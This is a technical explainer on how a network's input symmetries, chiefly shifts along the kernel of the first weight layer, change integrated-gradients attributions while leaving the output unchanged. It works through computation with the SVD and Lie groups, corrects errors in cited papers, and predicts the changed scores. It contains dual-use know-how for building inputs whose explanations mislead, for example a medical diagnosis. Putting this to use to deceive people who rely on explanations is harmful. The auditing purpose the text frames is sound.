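# How a network's input symmetries can change its feature attributions without changing its output

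## Attributions, baselines and what counts as fooling them

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a neural network's output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap laid over the picture. For a network that reads tables, the features are the columns. A prediction involves too much arithmetic for anyone to follow, so people often use an attribution as a working explanation of the network's output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Specialists may use the highlighted regions to decide whether to trust the grade or how to settle a borderline one.

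Such an account can change while the prediction stays the same. Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *Algebraic Adversarial Attacks on Explainability Models*, trained a small network on the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, where each record holds 30 measurements from a needle sample of a breast mass and a label, malignant or benign. They altered the measurements in a record that the network classified as malignant. The network still classified it as malignant, but features that had ranked low in the original explanation now ranked high. (The paper mentions mean perimeter, mean radius, mean texture and worst area when discussing this change.) A doctor who saw only the second explanation would get a different idea of what the diagnosis was based on.

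The trick works because a network usually starts by combining the features into weighted sums, and two different inputs can give the same sums. The network's later computations are then identical for both inputs, but the attribution scores the individual features, which differ.

### Integrated gradients

The attribution method at issue is mostly integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced. It starts from the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes. The gradient at the input alone is a poor explanation because the network's output can be flat around that input. Their example is the one-feature function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at x = 2 is zero, so a gradient-based score gives the only feature no credit.

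IG avoids this by averaging the gradient over a whole line. The line starts at a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image, and runs straight to the input x. Write G for the average gradient along it:

G = ∫₀¹ ∇F(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

IG = (x − x′) ⊙ G

Here F is a single number, typically the network's score for one class, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each feature's attribution is its difference from the baseline times the average slope of F with respect to that feature along the path from the baseline to the input.

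Attribution scores compare the input with a baseline, so they depend on which baseline is used. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). IG gives each feature ½ when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives the second feature all the credit when the baseline is (1, 0), because only that feature changes. Neither result is a mistake, but an attribution quoted without its baseline is hard to interpret. How the choice of baseline affects the attack needs separate treatment.

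IG also satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). This holds because the output's rate of change along the line is the sum, over features, of each slope times that feature's displacement, and adding up these changes from start to finish gives the total change in output. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that the original paper stated the conditions for completeness too loosely. Their corrected version requires F to be Lipschitz continuous (its output never changes faster than some fixed multiple of the change in input) and to have a gradient at almost every point of the line used. The second requirement can fail even for an ordinary function such as max(x₁, x₂), which has no gradient anywhere on the line x₁ = x₂.

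Software approximates the integral with an average over finitely many points. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, and they advise developers to check that the scores add up to approximately the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at the baseline.

### A network small enough to differentiate by hand

The following network comes from neither of the papers on the attack. It has the structure that they assume, a linear first layer followed by some further function, and every quantity in it takes a line or two to compute:

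F(x) = (x₁ + x₂)(x₂ + x₃)

The first layer computes the sums x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₃. Its weight matrix W has rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), with one row per neuron and one column per feature. The rest of the network multiplies the two sums.

Take the input x = (1, 1, 1) and the baseline x′ = (0, 0, 0). The output is 2 × 2 = 4, and at the baseline it is 0. The gradient is

∇F(x) = (x₂ + x₃, x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, x₁ + x₂).

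A point on the line from baseline to input has the form (t, t, t), where the gradient is (2t, 4t, 2t). The average of t from 0 to 1 is ½, so G = (1, 2, 1). Each feature differs from its baseline value by 1, so IG = (1, 2, 1) as well. The scores add up to 4, as completeness requires. The middle feature's score is twice that of each of the others because it enters both sums.

In the approximate version with m steps, the summation formula in the original paper gives scores that are too large by a factor of 1 + 1/m. The scores should total 4, but they total 4.2 at 20 steps, which is exactly 5% too much, and about 4.01 at 300 steps.

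For the input (1.5, 0.5, 1.5), the two sums are again 2 and 2, so the output is again 4. Completeness requires the three scores, measured from the same zero baseline, to total 4, but it does not determine how that 4 is divided among the features. The recommended check on an attribution tests only the total, so the attributions for both inputs pass it.

### Input symmetries and the kernel

An input symmetry is a transformation of the input that leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. Adding (0, −1, 3) to (1, 1, 1) gives (1, 0, 4) and leaves the output at 4, since 1 × 4 = 4. But adding the same vector to the zero input changes the output from 0 to −2, so this addition is not an input symmetry.

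Going from (1, 1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5, 1.5) means adding u = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The first layer turns u into (0.5 − 0.5, −0.5 + 0.5) = (0, 0). Because this layer is linear, it turns x + u into Wx + Wu, which equals Wx for any x. If the layer also adds a constant b, as most do, its outputs for x and x + u still match, because b is the same for both. Every hidden neuron and class score therefore stays the same.

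The kernel of the first layer is the set of directions u with Wu = 0. In the example, this means u₁ + u₂ = 0 and u₂ + u₃ = 0, so the kernel consists of all multiples of (1, −1, 1). A kernel shift adds a kernel direction to an input. If the first layer has fewer neurons than there are features, its kernel always contains nonzero vectors, because it computes too few sums to determine all the features.

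At right angles to the kernel lies the row space, the directions that the first layer does respond to. It consists of everything one can build by scaling and adding the rows of W. Any input splits in exactly one way into a row-space part and a kernel part. For the example,

(1, 1, 1) = (⅔, 4/3, ⅔) + (⅓, −⅓, ⅓).

The first piece alone gives the sums 2 and 2, and so the output 4. The second contributes nothing to the output. A kernel shift changes only the second piece.

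Networks can have input symmetries other than kernel shifts. The example network also gives the same output when we swap x₁ and x₃, and some image networks give the same output when the whole picture moves sideways. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) shows a picture of a T-shirt and a transformed copy. A model assigns both exactly the same probability of being a T-shirt, but their heatmaps from Gradient SHAP, a relative of IG that averages over many baselines, plainly differ. The literature describes such transformations in terms of groups because undoing a symmetry or following it with another gives a symmetry, but the matrix W is enough to describe the kernel.

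### The symmetry-preserving axiom is a separate matter

Input symmetries can change IG's scores even though IG has a property called "symmetry-preserving". Sundararajan and colleagues call two features symmetric when swapping them never changes the function's output. Their axiom requires two such features to receive equal scores if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. For example, in a model that computes Sigmoid(x₁ + x₂ + …), two features that are both 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input must get the same score.

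In the example network, x₁ and x₃ are symmetric in this sense. They have equal values at both (1, 1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5, 1.5), so the axiom requires equal scores for them at each input. IG satisfies this requirement, and at (1, 1, 1) it gives each a score of 1. The middle feature scores 2 at that input, which does not violate the axiom because swapping it with either neighbour changes the function. The axiom compares two scores within one explanation, so it does not require the explanations at the two inputs to agree.

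The axiom alone does not determine IG's choice of path, although the 2017 paper claims that IG is the only path method (one that adds up gradients along some route from baseline to input) to satisfy it. Lerma and Lucas give a counterexample, a rule that picks a straight path when the two features have equal values at both the baseline and the input, and generally a curved one otherwise. The rule satisfies the axiom as worded, because the axiom doesn't cover cases where the values differ. Lerma and Lucas call the construction artificial and see no reason to give up straight paths.

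### The definition of an attack

Baniecki and Biecek, in their survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), distinguish attacks that alter the data from attacks that alter the model, for instance by retraining it so that its explanations mislead while its accuracy holds up. Kernel shifts alter only the data. Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2024), in *Algebraic Adversarial Attacks on Integrated Gradients*, set three conditions for an altered input x̃ to count as an adversarial example against an explanation method φ, given a tolerance ε:

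1. The input is close: ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ ε.
2. The output is equal: F(x̃) = F(x).
3. The explanation is different: φ(F, x̃) ≠ φ(F, x).

The first condition depends on the measure of distance. The 2024 paper uses the 2-norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, and the 2025 paper uses the ∞-norm, which is the largest change to any single feature. The distance between (1, 1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5, 1.5) is about 0.87 in the 2-norm and 0.5 in the ∞-norm, so with ε = 0.6 the pair fails the earlier condition and meets the later one. The gap widens with the number of features. If each of the 784 pixels in a small image changes by 0.1, the ∞-norm of the change is 0.1 and the 2-norm is 2.8. A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm, and neither norm directly measures whether a person would notice the change.

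The second condition requires the network's output to be the same number, whereas most earlier attacks, which search for a suitable change by optimisation, only have to keep the same predicted class. Kernel shifts meet the condition exactly, apart from rounding error, and this is their main attraction.

The third condition is very lenient because it requires only that the two explanations differ. If the scores changed from (1, 2, 1) to (1.000001, 2, 0.999999), the condition would hold, even though the scores would still add up to 4, the middle feature would still have the highest score, and no reader would notice the change. The definition sets no minimum size for the change and does not require the new explanation to mislead anyone.

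Good behaviour can even count as an attack under this definition. Crabbé and van der Schaar discuss a model that finds abnormal heartbeats in an electrocardiogram and gives the same output when the recording shifts in time. The highlighted stretch should shift with the recording, so that it still marks the same part of the heartbeat. The scores then change while the output stays the same, which satisfies all three conditions if ε is large enough.

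Other tests use different criteria. The stress test in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) searches within a fixed radius for the change that makes the two attribution maps most dissimilar while keeping the prediction the same, then reports how far the maps moved. Under the 2024 definition, a proof that adversarial examples exist for IG establishes that the explanation is not constant along the kernel. To judge a claim that an explanation was exploited, readers also need to know how large the change was, whether the leading features changed rank, and which baseline the comparison used.

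### What the attacker knows, and why an auditor would do the same sum

Both papers by Simpson and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to the network. To keep the output fixed under a kernel shift, the attacker needs only the first layer's weight matrix W, not the later layers or the training data. W determines the kernel, and any shift within the kernel leaves the output unchanged. To predict how the shift will change the scores, the attacker also needs the gradients of the whole network.

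Some attacks do not need such access. *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods* notes that existing black-box methods can target several kinds of explanation but typically need many queries to the model. Simpson and colleagues also describe work in which the attacker trains a surrogate network and transfers the attack to the real one. The transferred attack would normally lose the exactness of a kernel shift, because the surrogate has its own first layer and so its own kernel.

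Full access is a strong assumption for an outsider but a natural one for whoever built or is auditing the system. An auditor with the weights can compute the kernel, add a small kernel direction to a real input, confirm that the output is unchanged, and compare the two explanations. The unchanged output makes this a clean test, because an explanation may properly change when the prediction does. After a kernel shift, the auditor also knows that no neuron in the network behaved differently.

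The test is worth running even where nobody expects an attack. If there is a kernel, measurement error in a clinical record or noise in a camera will generally have some component in it. That component can change the scores without changing the network's predictions, so monitoring the predictions cannot reveal its effect. With a fixed baseline, the check on the total will not reveal it either.

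## Finding the input changes a network ignores

To find a network's kernel shifts, an auditor needs the first layer's weights and one standard routine, the singular value decomposition. The calculation starts by writing the network as F(x) = f(Wx + b). Here W is the first layer's weight matrix, for k neurons and n features, b is the bias, and f stands for everything that happens after the first weighted sums, including the first layer's own activation function. For a kernel direction u, the term Wu drops out:

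F(x + u) = f(Wx + Wu + b) = f(Wx + b) = F(x).

Simpson and colleagues gave this proof in 2024. It puts no condition on f, so the later layers can have any depth and any activation functions. But the input must enter the network only through W, and W must be a single matrix. The 2024 paper is imprecise about the second requirement. It describes Wx as the composition of all the layers but the last, which is linear only if those layers have no activation functions between them. In 2025 Simpson and colleagues took W from the first layer alone, which is the right choice for an ordinary network.

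### Computing the kernel

The singular value decomposition writes W as UΣVᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The columns v₁, …, vₙ of V are unit-length directions in the input space, all at right angles to one another, and the columns of U are the same kind of thing in the space of first-layer sums. Σ holds the singular values σᵢ, which are never negative. Together they give Wvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ, so σᵢ is the factor by which the layer stretches the direction vᵢ. The directions with a factor of zero span the kernel. In order, the steps are:

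1. Take W from the trained network, along with any rescaling that comes before it. If the software divides feature j by sⱼ before the first layer, a kernel direction u of W becomes a change of sⱼuⱼ in the raw feature.
2. Compute the full decomposition, with all n columns of V. Many libraries offer an economical version with only as many columns as the smaller of k and n. When k is less than n, that version leaves out kernel directions.
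3. Count the singular values that are not zero. Their number is the rank r of W.
4. Keep the other n − r columns of V. They form a basis of the kernel, so its dimension is n − r.
5. Add a random combination of them to a few real inputs and check that the outputs match.

Because of rounding, a computed singular value is rarely exactly zero, so the third step needs a threshold. The default in NumPy, the usual numerical library for Python, is the product of the largest singular value, the larger of k and n, and the machine precision. For a matrix with 512 rows and 784 columns in single precision, the threshold is about 0.0001 times the largest singular value.

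For the example network, the singular values are √3 and 1, with directions (1, 2, 1)/√6 and (1, 0, −1)/√2 respectively. The rank is 2, so the kernel has dimension 3 − 2 = 1. The third column of V, which spans the kernel, is (1, −1, 1)/√3 or its negative.

### Symmetries that multiply the input by a matrix

An attacker can also multiply the input by a matrix g. If g is invertible and Wg = W, then F(gx) = f(Wgx + b) = f(Wx + b) = F(x), so g is a linear symmetry. Simpson and colleagues call the set of all such matrices P_W. It is a group, so products and inverses of its members are also members. If Wg = W and Wh = W, then Wgh = Wh = W, and multiplying Wg = W on the right by g⁻¹ gives W = Wg⁻¹.

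The members have a simple form in suitable coordinates. Choose perpendicular axes so that the first r span the row space and the remaining n − r span the kernel. In these coordinates W becomes (W₁ 0), where the columns of W₁ are linearly independent. Split g into blocks in the same way, with A and B on top and C and D below. Then Wg = (W₁A W₁B), and this equals (W₁ 0) only if A is the identity matrix I and B is zero. So

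```
g = [ I  0 ]
    [ C  D ]
```

where C is arbitrary and D is invertible. An input with row-space part p and kernel part q goes to p and Cp + Dq. The part that the network responds to stays put, and g can change the other part almost at will.

The 2024 paper gives the transpose of this matrix, with the free block in the upper right corner, because its convention is to transform the input as gᵀx. The condition on g is then gw = w for every w in the row space. Both versions are correct, but mixing them causes problems in the next step.

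### Generating the matrices, with the transposes in the right place

P_W is a Lie group, a group whose members vary smoothly, so that one can travel from the identity matrix to other members along a continuous path. Its Lie algebra is the set of velocities with which such a path can leave the identity. The matrix exponential turns a velocity A, or generator, back into members of the group:

exp(tA) = I + tA + t²A²/2 + t³A³/6 + …

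If exp(tA) is in P_W for every t, then W exp(tA) = W, and differentiating at t = 0 gives WA = 0. Conversely, if WA = 0, multiplying the power series for exp(tA) by W leaves only the first term, so W exp(tA) = W. So when g sends the input x to gx, the generators are exactly the matrices A with WA = 0, that is, those whose columns all lie in the kernel of W. The simplest have the form A = ucᵀ, where u is in the kernel and c is any vector.

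In the example network, take u = (1, −1, 1) and c = (1, 0, 0). Then A² = A, and the series adds up to exp(tA) = I + (eᵗ − 1)A. With t = ln 1.5, the matrix is

```
g = [  1.5  0  0 ]
    [ −0.5  1  0 ]
    [  0.5  0  1 ]
```

It sends (1, 1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5, 1.5), the same changed input as before, and the output stays at 4.

The 2025 paper defines P_W by Wg = W but keeps the 2024 generators, which satisfy Aw = 0 for every w in the row space. These have the form cuᵀ, with the kernel vector u on the right when it should be on the left. The paper's proof relies on exp(tA)w = w, which was the correct condition under the old convention, but Wg = W requires exp(tA)ᵀw = w. In the example, replacing g by its transpose sends (1, 1, 1) to (1.5, 1, 1), and the output rises from 4 to 2.5 × 2 = 5. Transposing each generator fixes the error.

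Both papers also wrongly state that every matrix with a positive determinant is the exponential of a real matrix. The diagonal matrix with entries −1 and −2 has determinant 2, but it isn't such an exponential, because any negative eigenvalue of a real matrix's exponential occurs an even number of times. The error matters little, since products of several exponentials still give every member of P_W with a positive determinant.

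### Rotations need two kernel directions

Some of the results on integrated gradients use only the members of P_W that preserve lengths and angles, known as orthogonal matrices. To produce them, Simpson and colleagues take a vector y in the kernel and an unrestricted vector x, and form

Â = ½(xyᵀ − yxᵀ).

The exponential of this matrix is always a rotation, in the plane that x and y span. The paper's Proposition 4.5 says that it is also in P_W, "by construction". Multiplying by W tests the claim. Since Wy = 0,

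WÂ = ½(Wx)yᵀ − ½(Wy)xᵀ = ½(Wx)yᵀ.

For a nonzero y, this is zero only if Wx = 0 as well, so both vectors must lie in the kernel. Transposing does not help, because Âᵀ is −Â, a rotation the other way.

With y = (1, −1, 1) and x = (1, 0, −1), the recipe as printed rotates by about 1.22 radians and moves part of the input's kernel component into the row space. Applied to (1, 1, 1), it changes the output from 4 to about 3.85. The corrected recipe produces no rotation in this network, because a rotation needs two dimensions and the kernel has only one. The only orthogonal symmetry besides the identity is the reflection that reverses the input's kernel component. This reflection sends (1, 1, 1) to (⅓, 5/3, ⅓), and both sums remain 2.

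Anyone who codes the printed recipes will notice the problem if they compare the network's outputs before and after applying them. The paper's construction for handwritten digits adds kernel directions instead of multiplying by a matrix, so neither mistake affects it.

### A linear symmetry is a kernel shift that depends on the input

For any g in P_W and any input x,

W(gx − x) = Wgx − Wx = 0.

The difference gx − x is therefore in the kernel, so multiplying x by g adds a kernel vector that depends on x. In the example, g adds 0.5x₁(1, −1, 1), which is 0.5(1, −1, 1) at the input (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1) at (2, 1, 1).

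Conversely, for almost every input x and any kernel shift u, some matrix g satisfies Wg = W and sends x to x + u. If x has a nonzero row-space part p, one such matrix is g = I + upᵀ/‖p‖². It sends x to x + u because p·x = ‖p‖², and its determinant is 1 because p and u are at right angles. The exceptions are inputs that lie wholly in the kernel. The clearest case is the zero input, which a kernel shift can move but every matrix leaves at zero.

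So at a single input, adding a kernel vector can produce every changed input that the matrices can. P_W has n(n − r) free parameters and the kernel has n − r. For a layer with 784 inputs and rank 512, that is 213,248 against 272, but the extra parameters only give different ways to reach the same changed inputs. Simpson and colleagues also combine the two kinds of change, sending x to gx + u, and the same argument applies. An auditor who wants to know which inputs share an output with x because of the first layer can search the kernel without using Lie theory. The matrices remain useful for reasoning about what happens when an input and its baseline move together.

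### When there is nothing to find

If the rank of W equals n, the kernel contains only the zero vector and P_W contains only the identity, which Simpson and colleagues state as a corollary. The 2025 paper concludes that the attack needs fewer neurons than features. Having fewer neurons guarantees that the kernel contains nonzero vectors, but it is not necessary, because a wide layer can also have rank below n. For instance, if two columns of W are equal, raising one of the corresponding features and lowering the other by the same amount leaves Wx unchanged, however many neurons there are.

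A network that reads 28 × 28 grey images has 784 inputs. With 512 first-layer neurons, its kernel has at least 272 dimensions. At that minimum, random noise of equal strength in every pixel has on average 272/784, or 35%, of its squared length in the kernel. The networks in the 2025 paper have much narrower first layers: 16 neurons for the digit images, 16 for the 30 breast cancer measurements and 8 for the 20 features of network traffic. At full rank, their kernels have 768, 14 and 12 dimensions. The digit network therefore ignores 98% of its input dimensions, which makes it easy to change the input without changing the output. With 1,024 first-layer neurons, a nonzero kernel would no longer be guaranteed, and a weight matrix with no special structure would have rank 784 and therefore no nonzero kernel.

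Convolutional networks slide small filters over the image. This is still linear, and W is the large matrix that maps all the pixels to all the filter outputs. The example network's first layer is a small case, with the filter (1, 1) sliding over three pixels. The filter adds neighbouring pixels, so it gives zero on the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1). With more than one filter, a direction is in the kernel only if every filter gives zero on it. If we add a second filter, (1, −1), it gives 2 and −2 on the same pattern, so the kernel no longer contains any nonzero direction.

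A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, and one 3 × 3 filter without padding has 26 × 26 = 676 outputs, so the kernel has at least 108 dimensions. But nine linearly independent filters of this size, applied at every position, determine the whole image. First convolutional layers usually have more than nine filters. Simpson and colleagues are right that the kernel and P_W give symmetries of a convolutional network, but for many such networks the only exact symmetry they give is leaving the image unchanged. All the networks in their experiments have ordinary dense layers.

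Vision transformers instead cut the image into square patches and apply the same linear projection to each one. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours has 768 numbers, so projecting it to 384 leaves a kernel of at least 384 dimensions. In *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024) computed the kernel's dimension for several pretrained models and found exactly 384 for the small vision transformer. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 196 patches, and since the projection treats each patch separately, the kernel for the whole image has half as many dimensions as the image. The base model maps 768 numbers to 768, so the sizes alone don't require a kernel, but they found one with two dimensions per patch. The large model projects to 1,024 and has no kernel.

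In a graph network, each node, such as a person in a social network, has its own list of features, and a layer combines these with the features of the node's neighbours. The 2025 paper uses a layer of the form σ(Wx + Uz + b), where σ is the activation function, x holds the node's own features and z is a weighted sum of the neighbours' features after they have passed through another linear map, ψ. The paper also writes W for the matrix in ψ, and concludes that finding the kernel of ψ is enough. That works if the two matrices are the same, but in general they have separate weights, W_self and W_nbr. Since each node is also a neighbour of other nodes, a shift u of its features leaves the layer's output unchanged when both W_self u = 0 and UW_nbr u = 0. These shifts form the kernel of the matrix made by stacking W_self on top of UW_nbr. If there are 30 features and each of the two maps has 16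 rows and full rank, each map alone has a 14-dimensional kernel, but the stack has 32 rows, and in general its kernel contains only the zero shift.

| First layer | Numbers in | Numbers out | Dimension of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 512 neurons | 784 | 512 | at least 272 |
| Dense, 1,024 neurons | 784 | 1,024 | usually 0 |
| One 3 × 3 filter, no padding | 784 | 676 | at least 108 |
| 32 filters, 3 × 3, no padding | 784 | 21,632 | 0 if nine are independent |
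| Patch projection, small transformer | 768 per patch | 384 | 384 per patch |
| Patch projection, base transformer | 768 per patch | 768 | 2 per patch, as Liu and colleagues measured |
| Graph layer with two 16-row maps | 30 per node | 32 | usually 0 |

### Small singular values are almost as good

A layer with full rank can still barely respond to changes in some directions. Suppose the example network had a third neuron that computes 0.01(x₁ − x₂ + x₃), and the network added its value to the old output. The rank would be 3, so the kernel would contain only zero and a test for exact symmetries would find none. But moving from (1, 1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5, 1.5) would change the output only from 4.01 to 4.025. The smallest singular value, 0.01 × √3 or about 0.017, reveals this weak response.

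A bound follows directly from the decomposition. Let u be a combination of directions whose singular values are all at most σ. Then the length of Wu is at most σ‖u‖. If the rest of the network, f, is Lipschitz with constant L, so that its output changes by at most L times the change in the first-layer sums, we get

|F(x + u) − F(x)| ≤ Lσ‖u‖.

With σ = 0.001, L = 10 and a shift of length 2.8, the output can change by at most δ = 0.028. If the same bound holds for every class score and the top score leads by more than 2δ, the predicted class cannot change. Such a shift fails the strict condition F(x̃) = F(x) but meets the looser condition that the predicted class stays the same.

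For a network with ReLU activations, the product of the largest singular values of the later layers' matrices is a valid L. In a deep network, this product tends to be far too large to give a useful bound, so measuring the output change on real inputs is more informative.

Random matrix theory gives an approximate range for the singular values of a matrix of independent random weights with standard deviation s. In a layer with 784 inputs and 1,024 neurons, they lie roughly between (32 − 28)s and (32 + 28)s, where 32 and 28 are the square roots of 1,024 and 784. The largest is about 15 times the smallest, so a freshly initialised layer of this shape has no significant near-symmetries. A square layer of 784 neurons comes much closer to ignoring some input change, because its smallest singular value is typically of the order of s/28.

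Training can create near-symmetries. Pixels at the edge of digit images are often black (zero) in every training image, so the gradient for their weights is always zero. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, then moves those weights towards zero, with no gradient to counteract it. An auditor should therefore look at all the singular values of the trained matrix, because its rank doesn't show how close the nonzero values are to zero.

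Near-symmetries can also arise after the first layer. Liu and colleagues used gradient descent to search for them in vision transformers. They looked for a single noise vector that changes the class scores as little as possible when added to the patch embeddings of any image, and they included a term in the objective that rewards longer vectors. They then fine-tuned models to tolerate such noise, with the aim of making them more robust. If the fine-tuning works, the model has more directions to which its predictions barely respond, so its explanations can change in more ways without a noticeable change in its predictions.

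### Symmetries that the first layer does not reveal

The condition Wg = W covers only symmetries that leave every first-layer sum unchanged, but the example network has others. One sends (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (2x₁ + x₂, x₂, (x₃ − x₂)/2). It doubles the first sum and halves the second, so their product is unchanged for every input. For example, it takes (1, 1, 1), where both sums are 2, to (3, 1, 0), where the sums are 4 and 1. This map is a linear symmetry of the whole network, but it isn't in P_W, and no calculation with W alone could find it.

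Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, gave an early method for extracting such symmetries from a trained network without specifying them in advance. Moving x along a generator A changes the output at an initial rate of ∇F(x)ᵀAx. This rate is linear in the entries of A, so each data point gives one linear equation for a generator that leaves the output unchanged. LieGG collects these equations in a "network polarization matrix", with one row per data point and n² columns, and computes its singular value decomposition. The right singular vectors with singular values near zero are the generators of the network's learned symmetries, at least approximately. For a small step t along a generator, the average squared change in the output is about t² times the squared length of the matrix applied to the generator, divided by the number of data points. A small singular value therefore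 means a small change in the output, as it does for W.

For the example network with enough varied data, the polarization matrix has nine columns and rank 5, which leaves four independent generators. Three come from P_W, and the fourth is the trade-off between the two sums.

Moskalev and colleagues first tested the method on a function of two five-dimensional vectors that does not change when both vectors rotate together. An ordinary network trained on this function learned the rotations accurately, even from a small training set, and more data brought it closer to invariant. A two-layer and a six-layer network trained on rotated handwritten digits both learned some invariance to rotation, but neither became fully invariant. The symmetry in the two-layer network also contained some scaling and shearing.

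LieGG has drawbacks for finding kernel shifts. With 784 pixels, the matrix would have 614,656 columns. For images, LieGG therefore searches only among linear transformations of the picture plane, such as rotations and stretches, which need four columns. Most kernel shifts change pixel values in ways that no such transformation can produce, so this version would miss them. In the full version, if a feature is zero in all the data, then n columns of the matrix are zero, and the method reports n generators that leave all the data unchanged. It also checks that the output stays the same only at the data points, while Wu = 0 guarantees this for every input. When the weights are available, finding the kernel directly from them takes less computation and gives a stronger guarantee.

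The later paper *Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data* (Hu, Li and Lin, 2025) also solves linear equations built from a trained network's derivatives, and counts the singular values below a threshold to decide how many generators there are. Its generators combine terms from a chosen list, which can include constants and squares. A constant term adds a fixed vector, so these generators can express a kernel shift directly, whereas LieGG's matrices cannot. However, the method is meant for data that follow differential equations, and nobody has shown that it scales to the inputs of an image classifier. *LieStoNet* (2026) looks for symmetries in systems with random noise, and recovered the number of generators without being told it.

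Other methods are less suited to an audit. *LieAugmenter* (2025) learns the generators during training, so it can't be used on a finished model. *Learning Equivariant Functions via Quadratic Forms* (2025) criticizes LieGG for only diagnosing a trained network and not building a symmetric one, but an auditor wants the diagnosis. *Interpretable Discovery of One-parameter Subgroups* (2025) notes that most discovery methods target compact groups, such as rotations, whose matrices have bounded entries. P_W is not compact when W is nonzero and has a nontrivial kernel, because the block C can be arbitrarily large.

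In *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery*, Karjol, Laxmi and AP (2026) first use LieGG's condition, ∇f(x)ᵀAx = 0 for all x, then drop the requirement that one generator A work everywhere. At each point x, they look for the directions v with J(x)v = 0, where the Jacobian J(x) lists the gradients of all the outputs. These directions may differ from point to point, but where J has constant rank, they fit together into surfaces on which every output stays the same.

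Even if W has full rank, a network with 784 inputs and 10 class scores has at least 774 independent input directions that leave the scores unchanged to first order at any point where it has a gradient. In a smooth network, a straight step along one of these directions usually keeps the scores only approximately fixed. For example, moving the example network's input from (1, 1, 1) by t(1, 0, −1) changes its output from 4 to 4 − t². In a ReLU network, the scores can stay exactly fixed because they are linear functions of the input as long as no neuron switches on or off.

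If 512 neurons in the 1,024-neuron layer are on at a certain image, at least 272 independent directions leave their sums unchanged. A small enough step along any of these directions also keeps the other neurons off. Every neuron in the network then has the same output as before, so F(x̃) = F(x) exactly. The step is not an input symmetry, because it works only near that image. Exact attacks can therefore exist even when full rank rules out kernel shifts.

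Karjol and colleagues estimate J(x) without the network's weights by fitting a polynomial to sampled inputs and outputs near x. The method needs more samples as the number of features grows. Even a linear fit to 784 features has 785 unknowns for each output, so it needs at least 785 samples around each image the auditor wants to test.

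## Building the changed input and predicting the new attribution

Once an auditor has a kernel direction u, they can build the changed input with one addition, x + u. With a fixed baseline, the scores change by exactly u ⊙ G, so predicting the new attribution takes one multiplication per feature. In 2024 Simpson and colleagues showed that shifting the input one way gives the same IG scores as shifting the baseline the other way. They concluded that the scores change but did not calculate by how much. The formula and the bounds derived from it below are not in either of their papers.

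### The average gradient stays the same

Write the network as F(z) = f(Wz + b) again. By the chain rule, its gradient at any point z is

∇F(z) = Wᵀ∇f(Wz + b),

so it depends on z only through the first-layer sums. IG for the changed input averages this gradient along the line from x′ to x + u. At step t, the point on that line is

x′ + t(x + u − x′) = x′ + t(x − x′) + tu.

It differs from the corresponding point on the original line only by tu, and W(tu) = 0. The first-layer sums at step t are therefore the same on both lines, and so is the gradient. Averaging over t gives the same G, which leaves

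IG(x + u) = (x + u − x′) ⊙ G = IG(x) + u ⊙ G.

The argument requires a fixed baseline. It also requires u to be in the kernel, because other symmetries can change the gradients along the line. For example, the symmetry that doubles one of the example network's sums and halves the other takes (1, 1, 1) to (3, 1, 0), a change of (2, 0, −1). If we multiplied this change by G = (1, 2, 1), we would predict the scores (3, 2, 0), which add up to 5. The actual scores are (1.5, 2.5, 0), which add up to 4.

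### What follows from the formula

The changes in the scores always add up to zero. G is an average of vectors of the form Wᵀ(…), so u·G equals (Wu)·(…), which is zero. The total stays at F(x) − F(x′), so comparing it with the network's outputs cannot reveal the shift.

That check does catch coding errors. For instance, *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) prints the IG path as x + α(x − x′), which starts at the input and moves away from the baseline. Code that used this formula would give the example network scores of (3, 6, 3) at (1, 1, 1), which add up to 12 instead of 4.

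The approximation that software uses doesn't help detect a kernel shift either. Summing over 20 points gives an average slightly different from G, but it is the same for both inputs. With the earlier summation formula, the example's scores are (1.05, 2.1, 1.05) before a shift of (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and (1.575, 1.05, 1.575) after it, and both sets add up to 4.2.

Relative to its original value, score i changes by

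uᵢGᵢ / ((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)Gᵢ) = uᵢ / (xᵢ − x′ᵢ),

provided that the original score is not zero. The gradient has cancelled. If the baseline is black, a shift of 0.05 changes the score of a pixel at 0.9 by less than 6%, but changes the score of a pixel at 0.1 by half. An attacker who has W, the baseline and the original explanation can therefore predict the new score of every feature that differs from its baseline value, without computing a single gradient.

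A feature at its baseline value has a score of zero, however steeply the output depends on it. After the shift, its score is uᵢGᵢ. With a black baseline, a kernel shift can therefore make black background pixels appear in the heatmap.

Some kernel shifts leave every score unchanged. Suppose the network ignores feature j, so column j of W is zero. Changing that feature alone is a kernel shift, but Gⱼ is zero, so IG stays the same. This is a counterexample to a corollary in the 2025 paper by Simpson and colleagues, according to which every element of the paper's symmetry group except the identity gives an attack on IG.

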